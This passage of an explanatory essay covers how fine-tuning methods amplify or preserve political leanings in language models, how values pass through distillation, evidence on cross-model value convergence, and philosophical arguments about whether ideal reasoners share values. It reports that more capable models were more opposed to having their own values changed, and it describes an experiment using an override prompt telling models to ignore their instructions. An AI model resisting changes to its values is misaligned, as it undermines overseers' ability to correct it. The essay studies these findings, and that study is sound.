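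Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty, and they saw larger changes when they weakened it. But the penalty in the main experiment was already weak. It corresponds to β = 20, at which a 1-point difference in reward would ideally multiply the odds by about 485 million. Either the reward model barely distinguished between the stances or, more likely, training stopped far short of the ideal. The learning rate for DPO was also twenty times the rate for PPO and SimPO. Each rate was a recommended setting for its method, but some of the difference in the table may come from step size.

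PPO may not always preserve a model's stance, either. Models that had started with Alpaca became 37 points more opposed to immigration after PPO training to oppose it. This figure may be unreliable because the paper reports identical changes for a Llama model and a Qwen model on every topic, which is probably a mistake.

The models in this experiment had at most eight billion weights. Larger systems may show a similar pattern. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, which reports that supervised fine-tuning drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini.

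### How training turns a majority into a larger majority

Bhatia and colleagues' artificial pairs all favoured one side. Real feedback usually contains a mix of opinions, and Liu and colleagues tested such mixes. They used questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, and others that divide people by education and by religion. For each division, they built eleven training sets, raising the share of examples that gave one group's majority answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

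They compared five sequences of training methods, all starting with supervised fine-tuning. Besides DPO, they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question eight times and shifts towards the answers that scored above average. The earlier stages used an even mix of opinions, and the final stage used the uneven mix.

Most sequences amplified the majority. For example, if 70% of the examples come from Democrats and 85% of the model's partisan answers match the Democrats' answers, the amplification is 15 points. The highest possible average over the uneven mixes is 25 points. The middle column of the table averages the published results over three models and three divisions. The last column covers a separate experiment on removing a party preference.

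| Sequence | Average amplification | Models, out of 11, that no final mix could bring to balance |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 15.4 points | None |
| Supervised, DPO | 16.5 points | At most 2 |
| Supervised, GRPO | 8.9 points | At most 2 |
| Supervised, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 points | 4 (Llama), 5 (Qwen), 8 (OLMo) |
| Supervised, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 points | 3 (Llama), 7 (Qwen), 0 (OLMo) |

Some amplification is expected because Liu and colleagues counted only each model's most likely answer to a question. Even a model that had learned a 70–30 split perfectly would give the majority answer every time. When they used the models' full probabilities instead, the amplification was smaller but didn't disappear. It largely disappeared when the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering.

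The models' answers to survey questions that weren't in the training data also shifted towards the majority side, though less strongly. This shift levelled off once that side supplied about 70% of the examples.

When the last two stages were swapped, average amplification was 4.4 points with GRPO last and 12.9 with DPO last. The swap also changed which method used the uneven mix, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order. The two sequences that end in GRPO are a better comparison because their final stage used the same data. Adding a stage of DPO on evenly mixed opinions before it halved the amplification, from 8.9 points to 4.4.

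Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that GRPO gets little training signal. If a model gives one option 95% of the time, all eight of its answers to a question will be the same in about two-thirds of cases. No answer then scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that question. At 60%, all eight answers match less than 2% of the time.

### Which methods can undo a preference

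To test whether later training could remove a preference, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned eleven copies of each model on different data mixes, giving them political leanings that ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then continued training with each sequence, varying the mix in the last stage.

A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every model to balance, however partisan it was at first, with a final mix of between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. DPO preserved more of the models' initial preferences. An even mix left the models close to where they had started, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to reach balance.

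The training objectives help explain why. In supervised fine-tuning, a model's probabilities move towards the frequencies in the data, so an even mix leads to even odds from any starting point. In DPO, the data determine how far the model should move from its starting point. If half the pairs favour each answer, the ideal change is zero, so a model that starts at 9 to 1 should stay there. Balanced feedback is therefore another case of tied rewards. A developer who uses DPO on evenly divided opinions may expect a neutral model but get one that keeps its original leaning.

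The sequences that combined DPO and GRPO often couldn't restore balance, as the table shows. The penalty can't explain this, because the GRPO runs didn't use one. Without a penalty, the starting model shouldn't affect the ideal result in theory, but a model can only be rewarded for answers it gives. If it gives the other side's answer once in a thousand tries, that answer will appear in fewer than 1% of its groups of eight answers. The model is then much like the system that stopped giving short answers and never learned that people preferred them.

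These three-stage models also had more to unlearn, because both earlier stages in this experiment used the original one-sided partisan mix. The sequence that amplified least was also among the worst at removing an existing preference. A method that barely responds to the latest data will not exaggerate new imbalances, but it will also preserve old ones.

### Equal scores can hide different histories

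A model's earlier values may persist even when later training changes its answers. Liu and colleagues tried to push each of 297 versions of a Llama model towards the party it agreed with less. They either prompted the model to ignore its instructions and choose the other party's answer, halved the change in weights from the last training stage, or fine-tuned the model on 40 examples of the other party's answers. They then counted how many of the model's answers switched to the other party.

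The table shows the results for models that ended up on the Democratic side after three stages of training.

| Leaning after the first stage | Override prompt | Halving the last stage | 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 11% | 6% | 28% |
| Neutral | 54% | 8% | 41% |
| Republican | 6% | 57% | 83% |

All these models would score as Democratic on a questionnaire. But those that began as neutral followed the prompt about half the time, while those with a clear early leaning in either direction mostly resisted it. The models converted from Republican were the hardest to change with a prompt but by far the easiest to change back through further training.

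Halving the last stage removes some of the training that may have converted the model, so its result is partly to be expected. The 40 examples are better evidence that a trace of the old values remained, because they came from questions outside the test. The contrast was weaker in models with only two training stages, where the same examples switched 37% of the converted models' answers and 26% of the consistent models' answers.

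Two models can agree on every measure of present behaviour and still respond differently to the next round of training. This matters most for models whose weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune them. A developer who tests only the final answers could conclude that two models had converged, even though a small amount of new data would make them diverge again.

### Values can pass from one model to another

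A model can also pick up values from a source that its developer didn't think contained any. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues had teachers with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three collections: common-sense puzzles, academic multiple-choice questions and school mathematics problems. They then trained students from three model families on these answers alone.

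None of this material included requests for opinions about politics, education or religion. Yet in every combination of teacher training, subject and student, students whose teachers had opposite leanings moved apart in the directions of those leanings. This happened even on survey questions that weren't used in the teachers' opinion training.

The common-sense puzzles had numbered options, like the surveys, so students trained on them may partly have picked up a habit of choosing particular numbers. But the mathematics problems had no options, so that can't be the whole explanation. The students had at most three billion weights, and the experiment measured their opinions only through multiple-choice surveys, so it doesn't show how they would advise someone in conversation. But it suggests that removing opinion questions from a teacher's answers isn't enough to keep its leanings out of a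 student.

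## Do models from different makers come to share values?

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, and a teacher model's leanings can pass to students from other model families. Models from different makers could therefore come to share values even if nobody intends it. Some researchers suspect that this is already happening, and that models' values become more alike as the models improve.

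The argument for convergence starts from the idea that all models learn about the same world. A model that predicts text well has to learn how the world works, including what people praise, regret and forbid. If better models converge on one picture of the world, they should also converge on one picture of human values, which later training uses to build an assistant's character.

### One picture of the world

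A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text. One reason is that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations are suitable. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions, which rules out many unusual ones.

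Huh and colleagues also prove a limited version for networks that learn which things occur close together. Apart from a constant, such a network learns to measure the similarity of two things as the logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur together and how often they would by chance. If umbrellas and rain occur together four times as often as by chance, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.4, whether the network is trained on photographs or captions. The proof assumes that pictures and text each preserve everything about the events behind them, which real ones don't. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to show in a picture. Many statements about values are like this, so convergence on values would have to come mostly from text.

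The numbers in two networks aren't directly comparable, so researchers compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Suppose we have 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, we find the ten others that the vision model places nearest to it. We then find the ten captions that the language model places nearest to that picture's caption, and count how many of them belong to the ten pictures. The average share of matches is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

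Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Better language models also matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. This means that fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours (the items a model represents as most similar to a given item) were the same in both kinds of model, which is far above chance but far from full agreement.

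Other measures compare the whole pattern of similarities at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that these scores can rise even when models are not converging. Wider networks, which use more numbers per input, look more alike by chance. Deeper networks do too, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures, repeated the calculation many times, and counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of the whole pattern, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of nearest neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which things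 are near each other, but not on how far apart things are.

Even that is disputed. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the test set from 1,024 items to millions and found that vision and language models then agreed less about each item's nearest neighbours when the number of neighbours was small and fixed. Agreement held steady when the neighbourhood grew with the test set, to 1% of all items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that at least part of the drop is an effect of scale, since the nearest items in a huge set are much closer together. It also finds that a corrected global measure still rises with language model size when the data are prepared as Huh and colleagues prepared them, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in the kind of structure they compare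 as well as in scale. My best summary of the evidence is that models agree on broad groupings and much less on fine distinctions.

Models could also represent the world in the same way but have opposite preferences. Two companies could build reward models on identical networks, one adding a point for flattery and the other subtracting one. The networks would have a nearest-neighbour score of 1, but the reward models would have opposite preferences about flattery. A model has to represent what people value to predict what they write, but it doesn't have to share those values. Showing that values converge therefore requires evidence about models' preferences.

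### More capable models, more similar preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for evidence of shared values in 23 language models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the right to own property, and made each model choose the one it preferred from many pairs. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would be scored as indifferent.

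To turn the choices into scores, they used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. Fitting means finding the averages and variances that best reproduce the choices. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this one gives each outcome its own variance, so a language model can be firm about one outcome and undecided about another.

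The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, fell below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues compared every pair of models and found that their utilities were substantially more similar when the models had greater general knowledge and ability. They call this utility convergence.

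Most current models shared left-leaning preferences on 150 proposals for US policy. More capable models also tended to dislike outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, though there were exceptions. They were also more opposed to having their own values changed. The study found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but this result concerns a single model, so it isn't evidence of a shared value.

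*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) similarly reports that highly capable models had concentrated value profiles that were stable across families, while smaller models had scattered ones. But profiles also shifted between successive releases of the same family, so if the models are converging, the values they converge on change with their training.

Part of the apparent convergence may come from larger models answering more consistently. Suppose two models have identical values, but chance accounts for half the variation in each one's fitted utilities. Their measured similarity will be about 0.5. If chance accounts for only a tenth of the variation in two larger models, their similarity will be about 0.9, even though their values are no closer. The weaker models in the study chose less consistently. One could check for this effect by fitting utilities separately to two halves of a model's choices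 and comparing the results, since the similarity between the halves is roughly the most we could expect between two different models.

Models also don't converge on every question. The gap between Llama and Gemma models over "freedom" and "love" generally grows with model size. Two models could agree about most of the 500 outcomes and still diverge on a question like that.

### What forced choices can hide

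Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* did not let models decline to choose. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in eleven countries, using two scales. On a four-point scale that forced it to take a side, it ranked some countries above others, much as *Utility Engineering* had found. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" every time.

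Other models also avoid taking sides when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 language models about their preferences and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". They chose one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. The rate varied widely by model family, so models from different makers differ in how readily they state a preference.

Khan and colleagues also gave five leading models 180 survey questions in different answer formats. Reversing the options, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. In a second test, models compared job applicants' cover letters written to express different cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before their ratings considerably changed several of their preferences. Two models that agree on one version of a questionnaire may therefore disagree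 on another. Showing each pair in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, addresses the effect of option order, but not the effects of answer format or of asking for reasons first.

Still, a neutral answer doesn't prove that a model has no preference. It may decline to rank human lives when it can, yet consistently favor the same ones when a task forces it to choose. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility fitting on seven newer models, with outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

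Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these preferences motivate the models. They asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. AI judges that couldn't see the promised outcome compared the results. They chose the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly in 51.2% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect differences in quality, since they chose the work done after an explicit appeal for effort in 76.8% of comparisons.

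A model's utilities seem to predict what it picks when someone asks it to choose, but not how hard it works. Similarly, a translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Similar utilities in two models are therefore decent evidence that the models will answer such questions alike, but much weaker evidence about how they will act in other situations.

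### Similar answers to open questions

People mostly ask models for advice, ideas and text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

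Answers to unrelated requests are a weak baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lower end of the range between models. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of the original tests. Some repetition therefore remains, but those original pairs came from the same model, so they don't show how much similarity remains between models from different makers.

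Counting ideas directly gives better evidence. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Nobody knows whether people today would give more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models wrote most of the supposedly human answers.

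*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 features of their answers. On its scale, 1 means two different models' answers are as alike as two answers from one model, and 0 means they are no more alike than random pairs. Overall meaning scored 0.91, one measure of shared wording 0.34, and the way answers open 0.12. Between 2024 and 2026, models became more consistent with themselves. Different models' answers grew closer in overall meaning but moved further apart on 14 of the 21 features where the distance between models changed significantly.

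Two models' answers can be similar in meaning and still reflect different values. "You should report your colleague" and "You should not report your colleague" share a topic and nearly all their words, so an embedding may place them close together. A better test would count how often two models recommend the same action.

Models can also share habits that have little to do with values or facts. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked models for random numbers and varied the opening words of the reply. A base model might favour 7 after one opening and 1 after another. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly all openings led to the same pattern, which closely matched the one the base model had produced after one particular opening.

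Samanta and colleagues also found matches across model families. They searched the base model of one family, such as OLMo 2, for the opening whose pattern was closest to the fine-tuned answers of another, such as Tulu 3, which is built on Llama. As the second family's training continued, its answers concentrated further on the numbers that this pattern favoured. The match was only partly a prediction, because the researchers picked the best of 100 openings after looking at the fine-tuned answers, so only the later stages of training tested it. The two families also aren't independent in the usual sense, because the same institute did the later training for both, with similar methods.

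### Five possible causes

A request for a random digit has no correct answer, so a common truth can't explain why two models favour the same digit. At least some similarity between models must come from how people build them. The table lists the main possible causes.

| Possible cause | What we should see | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared internet text | Base models agree before any later training | Pretrain models on text from separate languages or communities |
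| Training on other models' outputs | Models share one teacher's quirks, which spread after its release | Train twin models with and without chatbot-written text |
| Similar rating guidelines | Agreement appears in later training, mostly on qualities the guidelines mention | Train copies of one base model on ratings made under different guidelines |
| Similar company policies | Agreement is strongest on legally or commercially sensitive topics and shifts when policies change | Change only the rules for those topics and keep everything else fixed |
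| A common truth | Capable models agree despite different data and rules, and overcome errors in their data | Fill one model's training text with a popular error and see whether greater ability corrects it |

Guidelines and policies are the hardest pair to separate, because companies write their policies into the guidelines. Researchers could more easily tell them apart by looking at a topic that the guidelines cover but that carries no legal or commercial risk, such as how much detail an answer should give.

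Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data drives utility convergence, but they compared finished models and didn't vary the data. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and contamination from AI-written text, but leave the question open. Liu and colleagues show in a distillation experiment that a student model can pick up a teacher's leanings from its answers, but they don't show how much of the similarity between commercial models comes from this.

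Qiu and colleagues followed two training pipelines and found that each model's own habits of presentation emerged during supervised fine-tuning, while later stages generally made the models' answers more similar in meaning. Training can thus make models less alike in presentation and more alike in meaning, so it is hard to infer from finished models what caused their similarities and differences.

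A cleaner experiment would pretrain models on two separate bodies of text, neither containing chatbot output, and then train copies of each under two different sets of guidelines, using several model sizes and random seeds. If models with the same text agreed most, whatever their guidelines, the shared text would be the most likely cause. Later training would be the more likely cause if agreement was highest among models with the same guidelines. If models from all four combinations grew more alike with size, it would be more plausible that they were converging on a common truth, although both bodies of text would still come from people with many of the same biases.

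In Chang and colleagues' small models, refusals depended more on the pretraining seed than on the data. This is a reason to be cautious about attributing every detail that two models have in common to shared training text.

### How much should agreement persuade us?

Suppose ten models endorse the same claim about how people ought to treat each other. Assume that such claims can be true, and that each model is right about them 70% of the time. Someone who starts out undecided should multiply the odds by 0.7/0.3 for each independent endorsement. Ten independent endorsements would make the odds about 4,800 to 1 in favour of the claim.

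If all ten models repeat one source that is right 70% of the time, their agreement counts as only one endorsement, and the odds that the claim is true are 2.3 to 1. Even a 10% chance that they are repeating one source lowers the odds from 4,800 to 1, the figure for independent models, to about 3.2 to 1. Ten independent models would almost never all make the same mistake, so if the claim is false, a common source is by far the most likely explanation for their agreement.

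Real models have so much in common that 10% is probably too low. A company that uses a competitor's model to check its own model's values may therefore miss the errors that matter most, which both models learned from the same text. Eisenstein and colleagues' combined reward models had this problem when they all gave higher scores to wordy summaries.

Agreement between models should count as stronger evidence of convergence when their training data differ, and as the strongest when the data favor the opposite view. If several models learned from text that mostly approves of a practice, and their developers gave them no instructions about it, their shared approval would be very weak evidence. Shared disapproval would be much stronger evidence, because the prevailing opinion in their data couldn't explain it.

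## Is there one set of values for learners to converge on?

If models came to reject a practice that their training text presented favorably, something other than the text would be making them converge. In the convergence theorems, a true value did this. The pessimist and the optimist ended up with nearly the same approval rate, even on separate samples, because both samples reflected the same true rate. Theorems like these can't apply to human values until someone specifies what corresponds to the true rate.

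In an example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A value learner should give him box A if its target is his present preferences as he states them, and box B if its target is what he would prefer after learning more and thinking longer. A third possible target is moral truth, which may not depend on Fred's preferences at all. If the diamond belongs to someone else, for example, perhaps Fred should get neither box.

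Two learners with different targets can disagree even if they have unlimited data and make no mistakes. If the target is people's present preferences, it also differs from person to person. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, points out that people want to avoid their own starvation much more than they want to prevent starvation in general. No single set of values could match everyone's present preferences, so a common target would have to come from reflection or from moral truth.

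### Would fully rational people want the same things?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that reflection could lead people to a single set of values. On his account, fully rational people have no false beliefs, know all the relevant facts, reason correctly and have coherent desires. He claimed that all such people would share the same basic desires. Without this agreement, he thought, nobody would have normative reasons, which are considerations that justify acting one way rather than another.

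The obvious objection to convergence is that rational people have different tastes. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, explains Smith's reply that a beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that anyone who prefers beer has a reason to order beer, so their tastes count as part of their circumstances. But ideals differ from tastes. Someone who dislikes spinach may be happy to eat it if they come to like it, while someone who opposes cruelty wants not to be cruel even if they come to enjoy it. For full convergence, rational people would have to agree on which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share all the ideals, including purely personal ones such as always dressing fashionably.

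Sobel also denies that reasons depend on agreement. A person who prefers chocolate ice cream has a reason to choose it even if equally rational people prefer vanilla, and Sobel thinks it is coherent to hold that all reasons are like this. If so, a value learner can have a target even if people's values don't converge. Two learners could converge on what Fred would want after reflection, even if Fred and his neighbour would never agree.

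Smith's claim was also very demanding, because it covered every possible rational being. Even if everyone alive wanted only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, since other beings might have wanted something else. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* points out that requiring unanimity makes Smith's theory vulnerable to the philosopher Gilbert Harman's objection about a successful criminal. A single criminal who was fully rational and still wanted to keep committing crimes would refute the claim.

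### Reflective equilibrium can have several resting points

Thirty years later, Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, calls the original defence of convergence a failure. It relied on reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until they all fit together. A puzzle based on the work of the philosopher Peter Singer shows how this works. Many people find all three of these claims plausible:

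- It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is acceptable to buy an expensive suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally important difference between the two cases.

The claims can't all be true, but dropping any one of them restores consistency. People who drop the second must give away a lot of money, while people who drop the third can keep buying suits. Consistency alone doesn't determine which claim to drop, so where people end up depends on how confident they were in each claim at the start and how much weight they give to simple principles.

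Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who go through this process and take each other's arguments seriously. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who judges actions by how much well-being they produce. Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who judges them by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each has found reasons to reject the other's premises. Smith can't say which of them started from bad premises without already knowing which values are correct, which is what the agreement of ideal reasoners was meant to determine.

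Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that the process should also take in psychology, economics and rival moral theories, which would expose more mistakes. This helps when a judgement rests on a factual error, such as a false belief about what a donation achieves, but Shinger and Shcanlon may have no such errors left. Defenders can also say that the method is meant to show what each person is justified in believing, not to bring everyone to the same beliefs. That is a fair defence of the method, but it gives up on a single set of values for everyone to converge on. A more useful reply for value learning is that the judgements people end up with overlap. Shinger and Shcanlon disagree about a lot, but both will condemn torturing people for fun.

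Smith now argues for a smaller area of agreement, starting from what it takes to be a good agent. An agent acts on its desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them, and an ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do. But what it does now may damage its ability to act well later, and other agents may interfere. Smith concludes that all ideal agents would want everyone to be able to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and would want not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability. Their other desires could differ.

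The new argument avoids the circle, but it assumes that an agent is more ideal if its success doesn't depend on luck or on dominating others, and that ideal agents live among other ideal agents. A dictator who could defeat every rival might see no reason to accept either assumption. Smith also requires only that the two shared desires be "suitably strong", which seems to let ideal agents disagree about how much interference is acceptable to help someone.

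### Moral truth might not bring people together

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Many of them expect inquiry to correct moral errors over time, as it has in science. They can point out that some moral disputes are really about facts. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. It also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that philosophy has progressed slowly because human brains are badly suited to it. If so, more capable minds might settle questions that people haven't.

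But a moral truth could exist without anyone finding it. Diaconis and Freedman showed that even a Bayesian learner with endless data can settle on the wrong value of a real quantity. Moral inquiry has a further difficulty, because its main data are people's moral judgements, which nobody can check against the moral facts.

People might also discover the moral truth and not act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether sincerely believing that something is wrong always gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If it does, Forethought suggests, people may avoid learning moral facts that would make them act against their interests. If it doesn't, they may accept that they ought to give more to charity and still not do it. In either case, a learner that aimed at moral truth would end up with different values from one that aimed at what people want.

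### Reflection may depend on its starting point and its order

The philosopher Sharon Street denies that reasoning by itself leads people to any particular values. On Street's view, a person's reasons follow from the values they already have, and almost nothing follows from merely being someone who values things. In a 2009 paper, Street argued that a perfectly coherent person could be indifferent to what happens to them on future Tuesdays. This person would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Wednesday, without being mistaken about any fact.

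If Street is right, Smith's original claim about every possible rational being is false. But people who are indifferent to future Tuesdays seem to be rare or non-existent, so the example doesn't show that real people would fail to agree. Humans have similar bodies and needs, and might reach similar values because their starting values are similar. On this view, their agreement would be a fact about humans, and would give a being with different starting values no reason to adopt the same values.

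Even a single person's reflection may have more than one possible outcome. Suppose Maya is undecided about whether she owes more to her family than to strangers. She will consider ten equally good arguments, five on each side. Each argument multiplies the odds of its conclusion by 4, unless she already leans the other way. In that case she finds it less convincing, and it multiplies the odds by only 2.

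If Maya alternates between the two sides and begins with an argument for treating strangers equally, her odds rise to 4 to 1 in favour of equal treatment. The first argument for family lowers them to 2 to 1. After all ten arguments, the odds are 32 to 1, so she is 97% sure that she should treat strangers equally. If she begins with an argument for family instead, she ends up 97% sure that she owes her family more.

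A learner that gave each argument a fixed weight would end at even odds in both cases. Maya is more like Rabin and Schrag's biased learner, which misreads evidence against its current view. But that learner was wrong relative to a true hypothesis. If the target is whatever Maya would conclude after reflection, there is no independent answer that would make her conclusion under either order a mistake.

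Maya could notice that the order of the arguments affects her conclusion and decide to give every argument its full weight, which would leave her undecided. But this is also a choice about how to reflect, and she might have reasons against it. For example, some people think that part of being committed to your family is being hard to persuade to neglect them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this problem in *On the limits of idealized values*, a 2021 essay that Forethought cites. He examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value, and asks what counts as idealising. Suppose a novel contains no false statements but turns most of its readers into egoists. An idealising procedure that includes reading it may produce different values from one that leaves it out. We can't choose between the procedures by checking which one finds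 the right values, because on this view the procedure determines which values are right.

Asking the person which procedure to use doesn't fully solve the problem. Their present opinions about how to reflect may conflict or rest on mistakes, and we can't use their idealised opinions until we know how to idealise them. Checking whether the person endorses the procedure after going through it is too weak a test, since brainwashing could leave its victim convinced that brainwashing was the way to see clearly.

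There may also be no such thing as a fully informed adviser. Sobel notes that several philosophers, including himself and Connie Rosati, have found serious conceptual problems in this idea. One difficulty arises when someone is choosing between a sheltered life and a worldly one. An adviser who remembered living the worldly life could no longer experience the sheltered one as a sheltered person does, so it is unclear how one adviser could know what both are like to live.

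Carlsmith accepts that different procedures may still produce many of the same results, but thinks that people must ultimately choose which idealised versions of themselves to listen to. Designers of a value learner that aims at considered preferences face a similar choice. If two teams choose different procedures, their systems can learn different values from the same person, however much data they have.

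### Acting only where people's wishes agree

Yudkowsky proposed a way for a very powerful AI system to act on partial agreement. The system would predict what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would then act where these predicted wishes cohere. Yudkowsky calls the result humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

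Three properties make a predicted wish count for less:

- **Spread** is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is inconsistency, as when someone wouldn't want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person today.

Coherence differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The system would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

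Where humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made, the system would leave the options open and wait. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess, so that the attempt failed visibly and safely. An online entry also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky's clarification that "coherent" means the system should act only on the coherent parts of people's extrapolated wishes, and doesn't imply that those wishes will be coherent.

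The proposal therefore doesn't need everyone to converge, but it can achieve less the more they diverge. Leaving a question open also favors the status quo. If humanity's predicted wishes were evenly divided over whether to end factory farming, for example, waiting would let it continue.

The result would also depend on how the system extrapolated. If it simulated Maya's reflection in both orders, it would find a large spread in her views about family and strangers and give those views little weight. It would treat her as 97% sure if it simulated only one order.

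Yudkowsky expected the first version to have faults and wanted it to determine what humanity would like to replace it with. So later in the same document, he takes back some of the rules about how much agreement the system needs. Requiring broad compromise could make a bad first design too hard to replace, so a strong enough win might need to allow a complete rewrite of the design.

That makes the first design important. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable first designs might lead to different final designs, each best by its own standard. This doesn't trouble him as long as people end up somewhere nice to live. Coherent extrapolated volition may therefore be path dependent itself.

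### Would people in the future agree?

Forethought concludes that most people with power are unlikely to both form an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it, even under reasonably good conditions and with help from AI advisers far more capable than any human.

Disagreement today is only weak evidence for that conclusion, because people who expect agreement after a great deal of reflection also expect plenty of disagreement before it. Suppose the chance of seeing today's disagreement were 90% if reflection would eventually bring people together, and 100% if it wouldn't. Someone who began with a 50% probability of convergence should lower it only to 47%. Disagreement between people like Shinger and Shcanlon, who know the same facts and arguments, is stronger evidence, though a human lifetime may be too short to finish reflecting.

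Agreement today is also weak evidence for convergence. Most people value health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. People also have practical reasons to express the same views as those around them, and few have reflected much on their values. Forethought compares people to walkers who set out from the same place and will be close together after 10 metres, but perhaps not after 100 miles. If their directions differ by 5 degrees, they will be less than a metre apart at the first distance and almost nine miles apart at the second.

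The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If they are all heading for the same mountain, they will meet there whatever their first steps were. In Hegselmann and Krause's model, a slight pull towards the truth brought everyone into agreement, as long as it acted on every member. The main question is whether anything exerts a similar pull on values.

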